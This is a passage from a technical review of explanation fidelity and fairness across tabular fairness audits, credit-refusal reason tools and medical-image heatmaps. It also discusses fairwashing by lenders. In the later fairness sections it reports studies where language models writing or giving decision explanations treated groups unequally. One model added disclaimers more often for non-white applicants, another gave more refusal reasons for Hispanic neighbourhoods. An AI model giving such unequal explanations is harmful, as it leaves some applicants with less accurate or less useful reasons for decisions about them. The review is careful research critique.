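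Some of the smaller gaps could be noise. Balagopalan and colleagues repeated each experiment five times and tested whether the gaps were greater than zero. This is a weak test for the second formula, because an absolute difference is never negative and five positive values are enough to pass. The accuracy of the logistic regressions barely changed between repeats, which suggests that the test set contained the same people each time. For intensive care, that set had about 2,100 patients. Two equal halves of such a set, both with a true fidelity of 95%, would differ by about 0.8 points on average by chance, so measured differences of 1.4 to 2.2 points are weak evidence of a real gap.

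LIME's 20.6-point gap on income is far too large to be due to chance in a test set of nearly 4,900 people. The law school figure is less reliable than it looks, because the smallest racial groups in a test set of about 2,000 may contain only a few dozen people. A tester can check whether chance explains a gap by shuffling the group labels many times and counting how often a gap at least as large appears.

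### Where the 7% and 21% come from

In their introduction, Balagopalan and colleagues report gaps of up to 7% between groups and fidelity up to 21% below average for disadvantaged groups. The 21% is LIME's 21.4-point accuracy drop on the law school data. The source of the 7% is less clear. Zewe (2022), in *In bias we trust?*, the university's news article about the audit, says that on the law school data the approximations were wrong 7 percent more often for some groups. That fits the accuracy gaps of the additive model (7.3 points) and the tree (7.4 points), but LIME's AUROC gap on the same data was 6.6 points, which also rounds to 7.

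Neither is the largest gap between groups in the audit. LIME had accuracy gaps of 20.6 points on income and 12.2 on law school, and the intensive-care tree had the AUROC gap of 8.1. So 7% is not an upper limit on the gaps the audit found.

SHAP's gaps were zero by construction when its explanations used every feature. The gaps for both SHAP and LIME grew when Balagopalan and colleagues used fewer features on the intensive-care data.

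A likely reason is that a short explanation omits some features, and their contributions can be larger in one group. Suppose five features account for almost the whole output for most men, while the output for most women is the sum of many small contributions. A five-feature explanation will then fit the men better. The pattern was less regular for global surrogates, although small trees often had larger gaps. Since most people who receive an explanation see only a few features, Balagopalan and colleagues think their main results probably understate the gaps in practice.

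The audit's breakdown of the global surrogates only partly supports Zewe's statement that explanations are often significantly worse for minoritized groups. Across 16 combinations of dataset, black box and surrogate, fidelity was lowest for the majority group in 7, for the smallest group in 6, and for a group of intermediate size in the other 3, all of which used the law school data. A tester who checks only the groups they expect to be disadvantaged could therefore miss the group with the lowest fidelity. Balagopalan and colleagues did not examine combinations of attributes, such as race and sex together, because the samples would have been too small.

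### Judging a model's fairness from its explanations

An auditor who cannot inspect a model may examine a surrogate of it instead. One thing the auditor may want to know is the demographic parity gap, the difference between two groups in the model's average output, such as the approval rate. Balagopalan and colleagues proved how far the surrogate's gap will differ from the model's. Write the surrogate's output for each person as the model's output plus a residual, $g(x_i)=f(x_i)+\epsilon_i$. Then average within group 1 and group 0, and subtract:

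$$\bar g_1-\bar g_0=(\bar f_1-\bar f_0)+(\bar\epsilon_1-\bar\epsilon_0)$$

The left side is the surrogate's parity gap and the first bracket is the model's. The error in the surrogate's gap is exactly the difference in mean residual between the groups. This is arithmetic, so it holds for any surrogate, however badly it fits.

Suppose a lender's model approves 70% of men and 50% of women, a gap of 20 points. A surrogate approves 68% of men and 60% of women, a gap of 8 points. The mean residuals (surrogate minus model) are −2 points for men and +10 for women, so the surrogate hides 12 points of unfairness. A lender could deliberately search for a surrogate that does this, a practice known as fairwashing.

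Residuals have a sign and can cancel out, whereas the accuracy figures in the table count every mismatch. A surrogate might mismatch the model for 10% of men and 10% of women, leaving no fidelity gap. If all the errors for men turned approvals into refusals and all the errors for women did the reverse, the surrogate would still misstate the parity gap by 20 percentage points.

LIME showed the opposite pattern on the income data, where its accuracy for the two sexes differed by 20.6 points but its mean residuals differed by only 0.8. An auditor who used the LIME models to compare the average scores of men and women would have been almost right, even though LIME put far more men than women on the wrong side of the cut-off. The gap in accuracy may be because more men had scores near 50%, where a small error changes the label.

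So an auditor interested in demographic parity should measure the mean signed error in each group, and cannot rely on a small accuracy gap. Some other definitions of fairness compare only certain people, such as applicants who would have repaid. The same calculation works for these definitions, but the auditor needs to know the true outcomes.

### Gaps in which features SHAP selects

SHAP's perfect score in the audit came from checking totals. Dai, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness via Explanation Quality*, instead checked whether SHAP and five other methods, including LIME, picked out the right features. Their main measure leaves an explanation's top five features alone, adds a little random noise to all the others to get an altered input $\tilde x$, and averages the change in the model's output over 1,000 repeats:

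$$\text{prediction gap}=\mathbb{E}\big[\,|f(x)-f(\tilde x)|\,\big]$$

A large change suggests that the explanation missed something important. For logistic regression, another measure was how many of the explanation's top five features were among the five with the largest weights in the model.

The study compared explanations for men and women in German credit data and Portuguese school data, and for racial groups in reoffending data, using a logistic regression and a neural network for each dataset. It measured fidelity, stability, consistency over repeated runs and the number of features with a sizeable score. Of 162 comparisons between groups, 18.5% showed a statistically significant difference. On the two fidelity measures, 13 of 54 comparisons did, and SHAP had the most significant differences of any method, with 4 out of 9. Seven of the 11 significant differences on the noise measure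 involved neural networks.

If there were no real differences, about 8 of the 162 tests would still be significant at the 5% level. The actual number was 30, so some of the gaps are probably real, but it is hard to tell which. Dai and colleagues mention no correction for multiple tests, and with five runs for each group their test cannot produce a p-value below 0.008, so no single result could remain significant after a strict correction.

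Scores on the noise test depend on how sharply the model reacts to noise as well as on the quality of the explanation. If the model is more sensitive to noise in women's data, explanations for women will score worse even when they list the best five features. Repeating the test with five randomly chosen features left unchanged would give a baseline for each group.

The comparison with the model's weights has a different problem. SHAP measures each person against the average, so two groups with different typical loan sizes can have different top-five lists even when every SHAP score is correct. This could explain SHAP's one significant result on this measure, which was for sex in the German credit data.

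These findings are consistent with the audit because the shortlist a user sees may be less useful for some groups even when the full list fits everyone.

### A simulated admissions officer

To test whether such gaps would affect decisions, Balagopalan and colleagues simulated an officer who admits law students based on how likely they seem to pass the bar exam. The officer sees a model's prediction and either a good or a poor explanation. The table gives the assumed chance that the officer decides correctly.

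| | Good explanation | Poor explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Model is right | 92.81% | 90% |
| Model is wrong | 64.97% | 68% |

The values in the first column come from an experiment in which people judged the sentiment of beer reviews with the help of a model and LIME. Balagopalan and colleagues chose the values in the second column themselves, reasoning that a poor explanation could make the officer doubt a correct prediction but could also help the officer notice a wrong one. They set average fidelity at 85%, varied the fidelity for men and women by up to 15 percentage points from that average, and treated every low-fidelity explanation as a poor one.

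Larger fidelity gaps produced larger gaps in the officer's accuracy. US law schools typically have over 60,000 applicants a year. At that scale, the unfairness of the explanations alone would cause more than 200 wrong decisions, by the study's estimate.

They do not show the arithmetic behind that number, but a similar one can be calculated from the table. Suppose the model is right 95% of the time. Replacing a good explanation with a poor one then lowers the officer's accuracy by 0.95 × 2.8 − 0.05 × 3.0, or about 2.5 points. At the widest setting, one sex gets good explanations 100% of the time and the other 70%, so the officer's accuracy differs by 0.3 × 2.5 = 0.75 points. With 30,000 applicants of each sex, the officer would make about 225 more wrong decisions about the sex that gets fewer good explanations.

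The total number of wrong decisions does not change in this calculation, because one sex gains what the other loses, so the simulation is better evidence of unequal treatment than of 200 additional mistakes. The result also depends entirely on the second column, since the fidelity gap would do no harm here if poor explanations made no difference to the officer. Balagopalan and colleagues describe the simulation as a proof of concept and call for studies with real users.

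### Later studies

In *Understanding Disparities in Post Hoc Machine Learning Explanation*, Mhasawade, Rahman and colleagues (2024) applied the same two formulas to the income data. LIME was again less accurate for men, but the gap between the sexes was about 7 to 8 points for their neural networks, compared with 20.6 in the earlier audit. Their set-up differed in several ways, including a larger network and 1,000 altered copies of each person instead of 5,000. Both set-ups were reasonable, yet one gap was nearly three times the other, so a lender cannot assume that a published audit's figure applies to its own model.

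Studies from 2025 and 2026 have extended the question to language but have not repeated the four-dataset audit. *Gender Bias in Explainability* (Dhaini, Erdogan and colleagues, 2025) compared explanations of five small language models on sentences about men and women. In most of the data, the sentences came in pairs that differed only in gendered words, such as "she" and "he". The study used six explanation methods and seven measures, four of them versions of the deletion and insertion tests. Of 5,040 comparisons, 72.4% showed a significant difference between the sexes. In 54.8%, the averages also differed by at least a fifth of a standard deviation, conventionally a small effect.

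More than half of the comparisons came from tasks in which the model had to identify the gender in the sentence, where one would expect gendered words to matter most. The differences were less common on reoffending records rewritten as text, where 63% of runs showed a difference with ordinary deletion and insertion tests, but fewer than 40% did with tests that only partly mask each word.

Dhaini and colleagues also trained two of the models from scratch using only balanced sentence pairs. Over 80% of those runs still showed gaps, and they conclude that the explanation methods contribute to the problem. They may be right, but balanced data does not force a model to treat "he" and "she" alike. A model could label a sentence "female" if it contains "she" and "male" otherwise. Deleting "she" would then change the output and deleting "he" would not, so a deletion test would find a gender gap even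 if every explanation were correct. Their results partly support this, because different explanation methods often favoured the same sex for a given model.

A newer risk arises when a language model turns SHAP scores into a readable paragraph. In *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026) had five language models write such paragraphs for 100 people from each of four datasets, covering credit, employment, school and law school. All of these people had received unfavourable predictions. The researchers checked the text against the SHAP scores, so any errors they found are in addition to any SHAP makes in explaining the model.

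The most faithful model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, gave the correct direction for 98.6% of the top features, while GPT-4o mini did so for 71.2%. After correcting for multiple tests, Van den Bulck and colleagues found 19 differences in faithfulness between groups, none of them in the two most faithful models. Most of the groups they compared were of similar size, so near-perfect average fidelity left little room for a gap. The same average would not rule out a gap for a group that made up 2% of the people.

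In the employment data, having one to five years of experience counted in the employee's favour in every case. GPT-4o mini wrote the opposite in 37 of 39 paragraphs, apparently because it treated more experience as better. Because 53% of the women but only 26% of the men had that much experience, only 37% of women received a paragraph that correctly stated whether the most important feature counted for or against them, compared with 70% of men. There was a similar gap between younger and older employees. Telling GPT-4o mini that the younger employees were older made almost no difference (34% correct before and 32% after), so the errors came from how it interpreted the experience figure, not the age label. Hiding people's sex or age from it would not remove this kind of gap.

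Other 2026 papers measure different properties by group. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *GESD*, compare the stability of explanations between groups. *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes asking a language model to justify a decision and then to justify the opposite one. The score is one minus the similarity of the two texts, and a difference in average score between groups counts as a disparity. The method needs no access to the model's internals, but the score is only loosely related to fidelity, because a model could write two very different justifications without either being the real reason for its decision.

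Explanations can be equally faithful across groups without being equally useful. In the study by Van den Bulck and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed no faithfulness gaps, but when given the race of rejected law school applicants, it added a disclaimer that race and gender had played no role for 38% of non-white applicants and 12% of white ones. Within a 250-word limit, explanations with the disclaimer mentioned 10.7% of the features outside the top three, compared with 23.6% for those without it, so applicants who received the disclaimer learned less about their own cases.

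## Testing explanations of credit models

A lender that refuses someone credit must give its main reasons, usually no more than four. It first has to find the features that raised the applicant's predicted risk, and then translate them into reasons such as "too many recent credit inquiries". If it picks the wrong features, the applicant gets the wrong reasons, however carefully they are worded.

Older credit models made the first step fairly easy. Their developers chose a limited number of inputs and kept the correlations between them low, according to FinRegLab's *Explainability & Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (2023). A machine-learning model may use hundreds of features from a credit file, many of which record nearly the same thing. Suppose a model has separate features for payments 30, 60 and 90 days late. Each adds 4 percentage points to an applicant's predicted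 risk, while high card balances add 8. A ranking of individual features puts card balances first, even though late payments add 12 points in total. Another model could put all 12 points on the 60-day feature and make almost the same predictions.

### The FinRegLab study

FinRegLab, a US non-profit research organisation, and Stanford researchers tested whether explanation tools work on such models. In *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, Blattner, Stark and colleagues (2023) describe the study as the only public, independent evaluation they knew of that covered commercial tools for US consumer lending.

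The data came from a national credit bureau and covered 2009 to 2017. The team selected about 650,000 people who had applied for a credit card between November 2011 and May 2012, and trained models on roughly half of them to predict serious default on any card within two years. Two of the four baseline models, a logistic regression and a small neural network, used 44 features. The other two, an XGBoost model and a larger neural network, used all 652. The complex models predicted better, with AUROCs of 0.87 and 0.86, compared with 0.82 and 0.80 for the simpler ones. Four companies also supplied six models, one of which used 1,306 features.

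Five of the seven companies in the study supplied tools for identifying the reasons for a refusal. The team added four open-source versions of SHAP and LIME, for a total of nine tools. Each tool named four features for each of 3,000 applicants whose default risk was above 10% according to the XGBoost model, the study's cut-off for refusal.

Four of the tools picked the features with the largest positive SHAP scores. Two picked the largest SHAP scores regardless of sign, so they can list a feature that helped the applicant as a reason for refusal. For example, if a long credit history lowered the predicted risk by 15 points and high balances raised it by 12, this rule lists the long history first. The remaining three tools used LIME, and two of those also ignored the sign.

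### Two tests of fidelity

The first test looks for another applicant whose values on the four named features are as close as possible to those of the refused person. If those features really account for the refusal, the model should refuse the neighbour too. The second test improves the four features and records how far the predicted risk falls. For $n$ refused applicants, the two scores are

$$A=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\mathbf{1}\,[\,f(x_i^{\text{neighbour}})\le 0.10\,] \qquad D=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\big(f(x_i^{\text{improved}})-f(x_i)\big)$$

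where $f$ is the predicted risk of default. A faithful explanation should give a low $A$, meaning few approved neighbours, and a strongly negative $D$.

To improve a numerical feature, the team moved it by one standard deviation in the favourable direction, within the range of the data. In the main version of the test, they flipped every yes-or-no feature and gave every categorical feature a random new value, even if the change was unfavourable. They repeated both tests with four randomly chosen features. They also repeated the second test after replacing each named feature with the one most correlated with it.

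The table gives averages for each type of tool, with the best and worst tool in brackets. Changes in predicted risk are in percentage points.

| How the tool chose the four features | Neighbours approved, complex models | Change in risk, complex models | Neighbours approved, logistic regression | Change in risk, logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest positive SHAP scores (4 tools) | 4% (3 to 6) | −4 (−5 to −3) | 9% (3 to 17) | −7 (−17 to −1) |
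| LIME (3 tools) | 28% (20 to 42) | +1 (0 to +2) | 18% (16 to 21) | −12 (−19 to −4) |
| Random features | 33% | 0 | 27% | +1 |

On the complex models, the four tools that used positive SHAP scores passed every comparison with random and correlated features. LIME's features beat random ones in only 78% of comparisons on the neighbour test and 56% on the improvement test, and beat correlated features 56% of the time. The two tools that ignored the sign of SHAP scores came in between on the neighbour test, at roughly 15% and 24%.

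Two of the three LIME tools also ignored the sign, so the ranking rule could explain part of LIME's poor result. It can't explain all of it, because the third LIME tool used the sign, and even the best LIME result, 20%, was far worse than the 6% for the weakest tool in the top row.

Even with the best explanations, improving only the four features from the top row brought an average of just 13% of applicants below the cut-off for refusal. Blattner and colleagues point out that each feature has a small weight in a model with hundreds of them, and that many of these applicants were far above the cut-off.

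The neighbour test gives more favourable results because it compares real people. Someone with lower card balances probably also has lower utilisation (the share of their credit limit in use) and fewer late payments, and all of these differences affect the comparison. This means a feature that the model ignores could also pass the test if it is closely correlated with features the model uses. It would fail the improvement test, since changing an ignored feature has no effect.

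The improvement test also has a flaw. The tools reported which direction of change was favourable for their features, but the team inferred the direction for the random and correlated features from SHAP scores. A low income gets a positive score because it raises predicted risk, but the applicant needs a higher income to lower that risk. If the team relied on the sign of each applicant's score, as the study's appendix indicates, some of the comparison features moved the wrong way, which made them easier for the tools to beat. A second version of the test skipped unfavourable changes and gave similar results, but it would not correct a mistake about which changes were favourable. I would therefore give more weight to the neighbour test when comparing the tools with random features.

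For the companies' own models, the study reports only the improvement test. Predicted risk fell by 6 to 10 points, and 11% to 38% of applicants crossed the cut-off. The named features beat their correlated counterparts 62% to 100% of the time on the four models where the team could make the comparison.

### Model complexity and the choice of tool

Blattner and colleagues conclude that the gap between the best and worst tools is wider for complex models. The neighbour test supports this, since the share of approved neighbours across all nine tools ranged from 3% to 21% for the logistic regression and from 3% to 42% for the complex models.

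The improvement test gives the opposite result if one looks only at the size of the changes. Changes in predicted risk ranged from a 19-point fall to an 8-point rise for the logistic regression, but only from a 5-point fall to a 2-point rise for the complex models. This is mostly because four features out of 44 can move a prediction much further than four out of 652. Comparing each tool with random features is fairer, and by that measure the tools did do worse on the complex models. Eight of the nine tools beat random features on the logistic regression, including all three that used LIME.

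On the logistic regression, LIME even lowered predicted risk more than positive SHAP scores did (12 points against 7), perhaps because the regression is nearly linear. So a lender's choice of tool could depend on which model it uses and which test it runs. Because the data and the type of loan were the same throughout, these differences came from the models and tools, not from lending as a domain.

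No tool was best at every regulatory task either. Blattner and colleagues also asked companies to find changes that would get each refused applicant approved within a year. For the logistic regression, the companies proposed an average of 8 changes per person, which were enough to get 80% of applicants approved. For the larger neural network, they proposed an average of 137 changes per person, which were enough for only 27%. Of the changes proposed for that network, 43% were unrealistic because they were outside the range that people in the data had achieved in a year.

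In another task, companies looked for features responsible for racial disparities in the models' predictions. Dropping a few of these features made the models less accurate and did little to improve fairness. Automated searches for fairer models worked better, but they did not require explaining the original model.

### Grouping related features

Two tools can name different features but describe the same problem. One might attribute a refusal to the recent change in all of an applicant's balances, and the other to the change in store-card balances. A strict comparison counts this as disagreement, but a refused applicant would probably read both as "your balances are rising". The team therefore grouped the features and counted again.

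The table shows how many of the four reasons two tools had in common, on average, for the complex models.

| Level of comparison | Pairs of tools using positive SHAP scores | Pairs of tools using LIME |
|---|---|---|
| Exact features | 1.79 | 0.31 |
| 56 groups (kind of information and type of loan) | 2.13 | 1.31 |
| 14 groups (kind of information) | 2.25 | 1.51 |
| 4 groups (type of loan) | 3.10 | 2.41 |

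Blattner and colleagues write that grouping and correlations account for most of the disagreement among the high-fidelity tools on complex models. Their figures support this only for the coarsest grouping. The SHAP tools at first disagreed on 2.21 of the four features. Using 56 groups removed about 15% of that disagreement, and using 14 groups removed about a fifth. Using four groups removed 59%, but two tools that picked at random among four equally common types of loan would share about 2.2 reasons by chance.

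The study also measured how strongly the features in matching positions on two tools' lists were correlated, on a scale from 0 to 100. The average was 45 for the SHAP tools, 13 for LIME and 17 for random pairs. The SHAP tools chose the same feature almost half the time, and a feature has a correlation of 100 with itself. Their average could come largely from those matches, so it may not show that they chose closely related features when their choices differed.

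A lender can also group related features before calculating any scores. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) examines one such method, which researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed. It combines related features into factors, such as credit history, and compares the applicant with an approved reference profile. It then divides the difference between their risk scores among the factors, as SHAP does for single features. This would fix the late-payment example, because the three features would receive one joint score.

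Grouping does not settle how to treat factors that interact. In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and high utilisation together raise an applicant's risk score by 4, but neither raises it alone. Missed payments add 3 and recent inquiries add 2.5. The method splits the joint effect equally, giving each factor 2, so a notice that gives two reasons lists missed payments and recent inquiries. But correcting the utilisation alone would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either listed factor. If the utilisation figure was an error, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

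Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone fails in a different case, when either of two bad factors is enough to trigger a penalty. Correcting only one changes nothing, so neither would appear on the notice. Similarly, for about a third of applicants in the FinRegLab data, the features that a company named as reasons did not overlap with the ones it proposed changing to win approval.

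Changing the reference profile can also change the order of the reasons. Suppose each extra 10 points of utilisation adds 0.2 to a risk score and each year less of credit history adds 0.1. An applicant has 60% utilisation and a 4-year history. Compared with someone just above the approval line, who has 50% utilisation and a 10-year history, the applicant's short history matters more (0.6 against 0.2). Compared with an excellent customer, who has 5% utilisation and a 12-year history, utilisation matters more (1.1 against 0.8). Shanklin and colleagues favour a reference near the approval line because the applicant wants to know where they fell short. The bank's researchers allow this, but their own illustration uses a stronger profile.

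### Limits of the study

The credit bureau required the team to hide the names of some features, so nobody could test how features are turned into the reasons an applicant would read. Even if a tool chooses four excellent features, a lender might turn them into misleading reasons. The models were also simpler to build than a bank's production models, which go through many more rounds of testing and revision.

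Blattner and colleagues had no known correct explanations, so they could only compare the tools with one another and with random or correlated features. A tool that beats random features may still miss the most important ones. The researchers could have partly addressed this problem by checking the explanations of the logistic regression against its coefficients, but they do not report doing so.

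The choice of applicants also matters, because all 3,000 were selected using the XGBoost model, and the other models would have approved some of them. The fidelity results are averages over all applicants. The team inferred applicants' race and ethnicity for its fairness analysis, but the published tables do not show whether the explanations were less faithful for minority applicants.

### Tests from 2025 and 2026

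More recent credit studies have mostly measured agreement and stability, so they confirm only part of the pattern. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (Pratama and Tseng, 2026) used SHAP and LIME to explain a combination of five models trained on a public set of 32,581 loan applications. The two methods shared eight of their ten most important features overall but only one of their top three. Home ownership ranked first in LIME and eleventh in SHAP. This fits the disagreement in the FinRegLab study but does not show which method was right.

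Correlated features caused a subtler problem in the same data. SHAP ranked a record of past default sixteenth of 17 features, probably because the model relied on the loan's grade, which already reflected past defaults. A notice based on these scores would leave out the defaults. Pratama and Tseng observe that such a notice could be accurate about the model and still mislead the applicant about the decision.

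They also warn that the direction of income's effect was close to random, since its score had the more common sign for only 53% of applicants. I don't think this shows the explanations are unreliable, because scores measured against the average would split roughly evenly between positive and negative even if higher income always lowered the risk.

Pratama and Tseng then had Phi-2, a small language model from 2023, turn the scores into text. In the one case they audited, it wrote that the applicant's age, income and loan purpose raised the risk, when all three had lowered it. It also left out the size of the loan, which had by far the largest score. One case is not enough to estimate an error rate, and the newer models that Van den Bulck and colleagues tested made far fewer mistakes of this kind. Still, automatically checking whether the text matched the direction of each score would have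 caught the reversed claims with almost no extra work.

The evidence on stability is mixed. On German credit data, *Measuring the Fragility of Trust* (2026) found LIME's explanations less stable than SHAP's. LIME's stability score also varied with the model, from 0.64 for LightGBM to 0.79 for a random forest, although both models are built from decision trees. But *Beyond single-model XAI* (2025) rated both methods highly unstable for a neural network on home-equity loan data. SHAP's strong results in the FinRegLab tests therefore do not guarantee that two similar applicants will get similar reasons.

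Retraining a model can change the reasons too. Lin and Wang (2025), in *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management*, trained 100 XGBoost models on the same 30,000 Taiwanese credit card accounts, changing only the random seed. The models performed almost identically, with AUROCs between 0.774 and 0.781, but SHAP ranked only some features consistently, depending on how important they were. The explanations may still have been faithful, because each model could have used the features slightly differently. But the reasons given to an applicant could depend partly on which of several equally good models the lender deployed.

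*Shapley in Context* (Chen and Guo, 2026) reports a more reassuring result for models that read financial text. It proves that an input's actual value cannot get a negative score if replacing the reference value with it never lowers the output, whatever the other inputs are. The proof uses the same form of SHAP as the Wells Fargo method. It would also apply to a credit model whose developer had ensured that more missed payments never reduce the predicted risk. If an applicant had more missed payments than the reference, those missed payments would never get a score that lowers the predicted risk. The paper's experiments mainly test plausibility, by checking whether the scores match financial common sense, such as "strong" counting as a positive word.

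Some researchers have begun testing language models that make lending decisions themselves. *Hidden in the Reasons* (2026) gave four such models pairs of mortgage applications, one from a mostly white neighbourhood and one from a mostly minority neighbourhood. Mistral-7B refused the two versions at nearly the same rate, but when it refused both, it gave an average of 3.47 reasons for Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York and 2.56 for white ones. The extra reasons are hard to trust because the applicants' finances were the same, though the audit measured fairness and not fidelity.

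## Testing heatmaps on medical images

A radiologist reads a heatmap by finding the warmest colours and checking what lies underneath. But the colours are relative. Software usually rescales each map to give its highest value the warmest colour, and these maps have a hot spot even when the model predicts a 3% chance of disease. Maps can also be much coarser than they look. When Grad-CAM's 14 by 14 grid is stretched over an X-ray of 2,000 by 2,000 pixels, each cell is about 143 pixels wide, and the smooth edges come from blending neighbouring cells.

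Many studies score heatmaps against an outline that a radiologist has drawn around the disease. They keep the part of the map above some cut-off, $H$, and compare it with the outlined region $R$:

$$\text{IoU}=\frac{\text{area of } H\cap R}{\text{area of } H\cup R}$$

This score, called intersection over union, is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no overlap. If a nodule measures 100 by 100 pixels and lies inside one Grad-CAM cell, a map that marks exactly that cell scores only 0.49. The hit rate is a looser measure, since it counts how often the map's hottest point falls inside the outline.

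Both scores measure plausibility. The outline shows where the disease is, but no comparable outline exists for the evidence a model used, as Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues (2026) point out in *SVD-Fusion CAM*. If a model recognised collapsed lungs by the chest tubes that doctors insert to treat them, a faithful heatmap would mark the tubes and therefore score badly.

### The chest X-ray studies

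In *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020) tested the plausibility and fidelity of eight heatmap methods on networks trained on two public image collections, one for collapsed lung and one for pneumonia. A radiology journal published the study in 2021.

To measure plausibility, they treated each pixel's heat as a prediction that the pixel lies inside the outline, and scored the predictions by the area under the precision-recall curve, which ranges from 0 to 1. As a baseline, they averaged all the outlines in the training and validation data into a single map and used it for every patient.

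| Map | Collapsed lung | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Best heatmap method (XRAI) | 0.224 | 0.519 |
| Worst heatmap method (a smoothed version of Integrated Gradients) | 0.024 | 0.160 |
| Average of earlier outlines | 0.142 | 0.465 |
| Network trained to locate the disease | 0.404 | 0.596 |

The average map contains no information about the patient or the model, so it has no fidelity. It still beat seven of the eight heatmap methods on pneumonia because pneumonia tends to appear in similar places.

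Arun and colleagues tested fidelity by applying the weight-randomisation test layer by layer. Five of the eight methods failed it for collapsed lung and two failed it for pneumonia. Grad-CAM passed for both conditions. XRAI, the method that best matched the outlines, failed for both, possibly because it scores whole segments of the image and the segments don't depend on the weights.

The test was lenient towards some methods. A method passed if its maps for the trained and randomised networks were less alike than its maps for two randomly chosen patients. If a method produced nearly the same blob on every chest, even a small change after randomisation would be enough to pass.

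Arun and colleagues also compared heatmaps from separately trained networks, and most methods gave quite different maps for different networks. This is a weak test of fidelity, because two networks can reach the same diagnosis from different evidence. No method passed every test in the study, and Arun and colleagues recommend using a network trained to locate disease when the user wants to know where the disease is.

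Saporta and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, measured only plausibility, but with a much better human comparison. Two radiologists outlined ten kinds of finding on a test set of 668 X-rays from 500 patients. Three other radiologists then outlined the same findings, to show how closely one expert matches another. Grad-CAM generally did best of seven heatmap methods. Its average overlap with the first group's outlines was still 24% lower than the second group's, and its hit rate was 29% lower. For lung lesions, the overlap was 76% lower.

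Grad-CAM had better overlap than the radiologists on two findings. One was consolidation, in which fluid or other material fills part of the lung, and experts may simply disagree about where it ends. Overlap was worse for small findings and those with complicated shapes, and Saporta and colleagues suspect the coarse grid is the cause.

The network detected pacemakers, tubes and other devices very well, with an AUROC of 0.969, yet the heatmap's hottest point landed on the device only 36% of the time. Either the network relied on something else in the image, or Grad-CAM marked the evidence in the wrong place. Saporta and colleagues could not tell which, and they acknowledge the same uncertainty in all their results.

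They also found that heatmaps matched the outlines better when the model was more confident, and suggested that heatmaps might be safer to use in those cases. But the rank correlation between confidence and match was only 0.285 across all findings, and the match concerns only the heatmap's location. If a confident model relied on chest tubes, a heatmap that covered the lung would not make it safer.

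### The FDA scientists' experiment

Lago and colleagues at the FDA, whose order of testing is described in the first section, tried their criteria on 150 synthetic mammograms. Half contained one lesion, whose position and outline were known exactly. The model, a Faster R-CNN, draws boxes around the objects it detects. It was trained on images of fatty breasts with lesions 7 mm in radius, and the researchers tested it on 5 mm lesions so that it would make some mistakes.

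Lago and colleagues compared two ways of making a heatmap from the network's internal grids. Ablation CAM weights each grid by how much the model's score falls when that grid is switched off. Eigen CAM extracts the main pattern the grids have in common and doesn't use the score. They present the results as graphs and describe the direction of the differences but not their size.

To test consistency, Lago and colleagues varied the X-ray dose and rotated the images, then measured how similar the heatmaps remained. The model's accuracy was stable, but the similarity scores fluctuated noticeably. They conclude that explanation methods can behave inconsistently under subtle changes. The changes in dose may be subtle, but one of their examples is a rotation of 50 degrees, far more than a small shift in a patient's position.

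**Plausibility.** Ablation CAM overlapped the known lesions significantly better than Eigen CAM did.

**Fidelity.** The study ran two tests, one masking the hottest region of the heatmap and the other randomising layers of the network. Each test compared the heatmaps before and after the change and recorded the model's accuracy. Ablation CAM's heatmaps changed more consistently than Eigen CAM's. Masking Ablation CAM's hottest region also lowered the model's accuracy, while masking Eigen CAM's did not. The study concludes that Ablation CAM is more faithful.

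The drop in accuracy is the best evidence for this, because it amounts to a one-step deletion test. It would be stronger evidence if the researchers had compared the model's output after masking with its output before masking, rather than with the correct answer. When the model is initially wrong, masking an influential region can correct it, which raises accuracy even though the heatmap was right. The researchers also report no comparison with randomly placed masks.

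Their interpretation of the changes in the heatmaps is harder to accept. They show two images in which removing the hottest region left the model's prediction unchanged. In one, the heatmap barely changed, which they call low fidelity, and in the other it changed a lot, which they call high fidelity. But the unchanged prediction counts against both heatmaps, unless the model had enough evidence elsewhere in the image. The large change in the second heatmap doesn't show that it was faithful, because the heatmap is calculated from the image, and blanking part of the image could alter it whether or not the model needed that part.

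*Revisiting Trustworthiness of Saliency Methods in Radiology AI* avoided this problem by measuring the correlation between changes in the prediction and changes in the heatmap. A heatmap that changes a lot while the prediction stays the same would fail on that measure. It would also fail Lago and colleagues' own consistency test if the change to the image were small.

Independent evidence supports their low opinion of Eigen CAM. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues found that maps of this type barely change when they randomise the part of the network that makes the final classification. This is inevitable because Eigen CAM uses only the grids that come before that part. It can show where the network responds strongly, but not why the network chose one diagnosis over another.

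### Breast MRI and newer networks

Many recent image models are vision transformers, which split an image into patches and update each patch's representation using information from the others. Attention weights determine how much each patch contributes to these updates. Some developers display the weights as a heatmap, but a patch can have a high attention weight and still have little effect on the model's answer.

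In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) tested seven heatmap methods on a transformer that classifies breast MRI scans as no lesion, benign or malignant. The model processes a 3D scan slice by slice and then combines the slices. They had 1,022 scans, each of one breast, and used 116 for the test. They ran a deletion test on each method, deleting 5% of the patches at each step.

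The tests removed patches in four ways. Three replaced the patch with a fixed value: far darker than anything in the test images, far brighter, or equal to the darkest point in that scan. The fourth, attention masking, stops the network from using the patch. The table shows the deletion scores for three of the methods and for removing patches in random order, where lower is better.

| How patches were removed | Random order | HiResCAM | Gradient Attention Rollout | Grad-CAM |
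|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.355 | 0.358 | 0.346 | 0.347 |
| Scan's lowest intensity | 0.476 | 0.388 | 0.327 | 0.323 |
| White | 0.409 | 0.383 | 0.342 | 0.332 |
| Attention masking | 0.512 | 0.417 | 0.336 | 0.336 |

Poolpol and colleagues conclude that the ranking of methods depends strongly on how patches are removed, but the table doesn't really show that. Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout are the best two in every row, and they never differ by more than 0.01, well within the margin of error.

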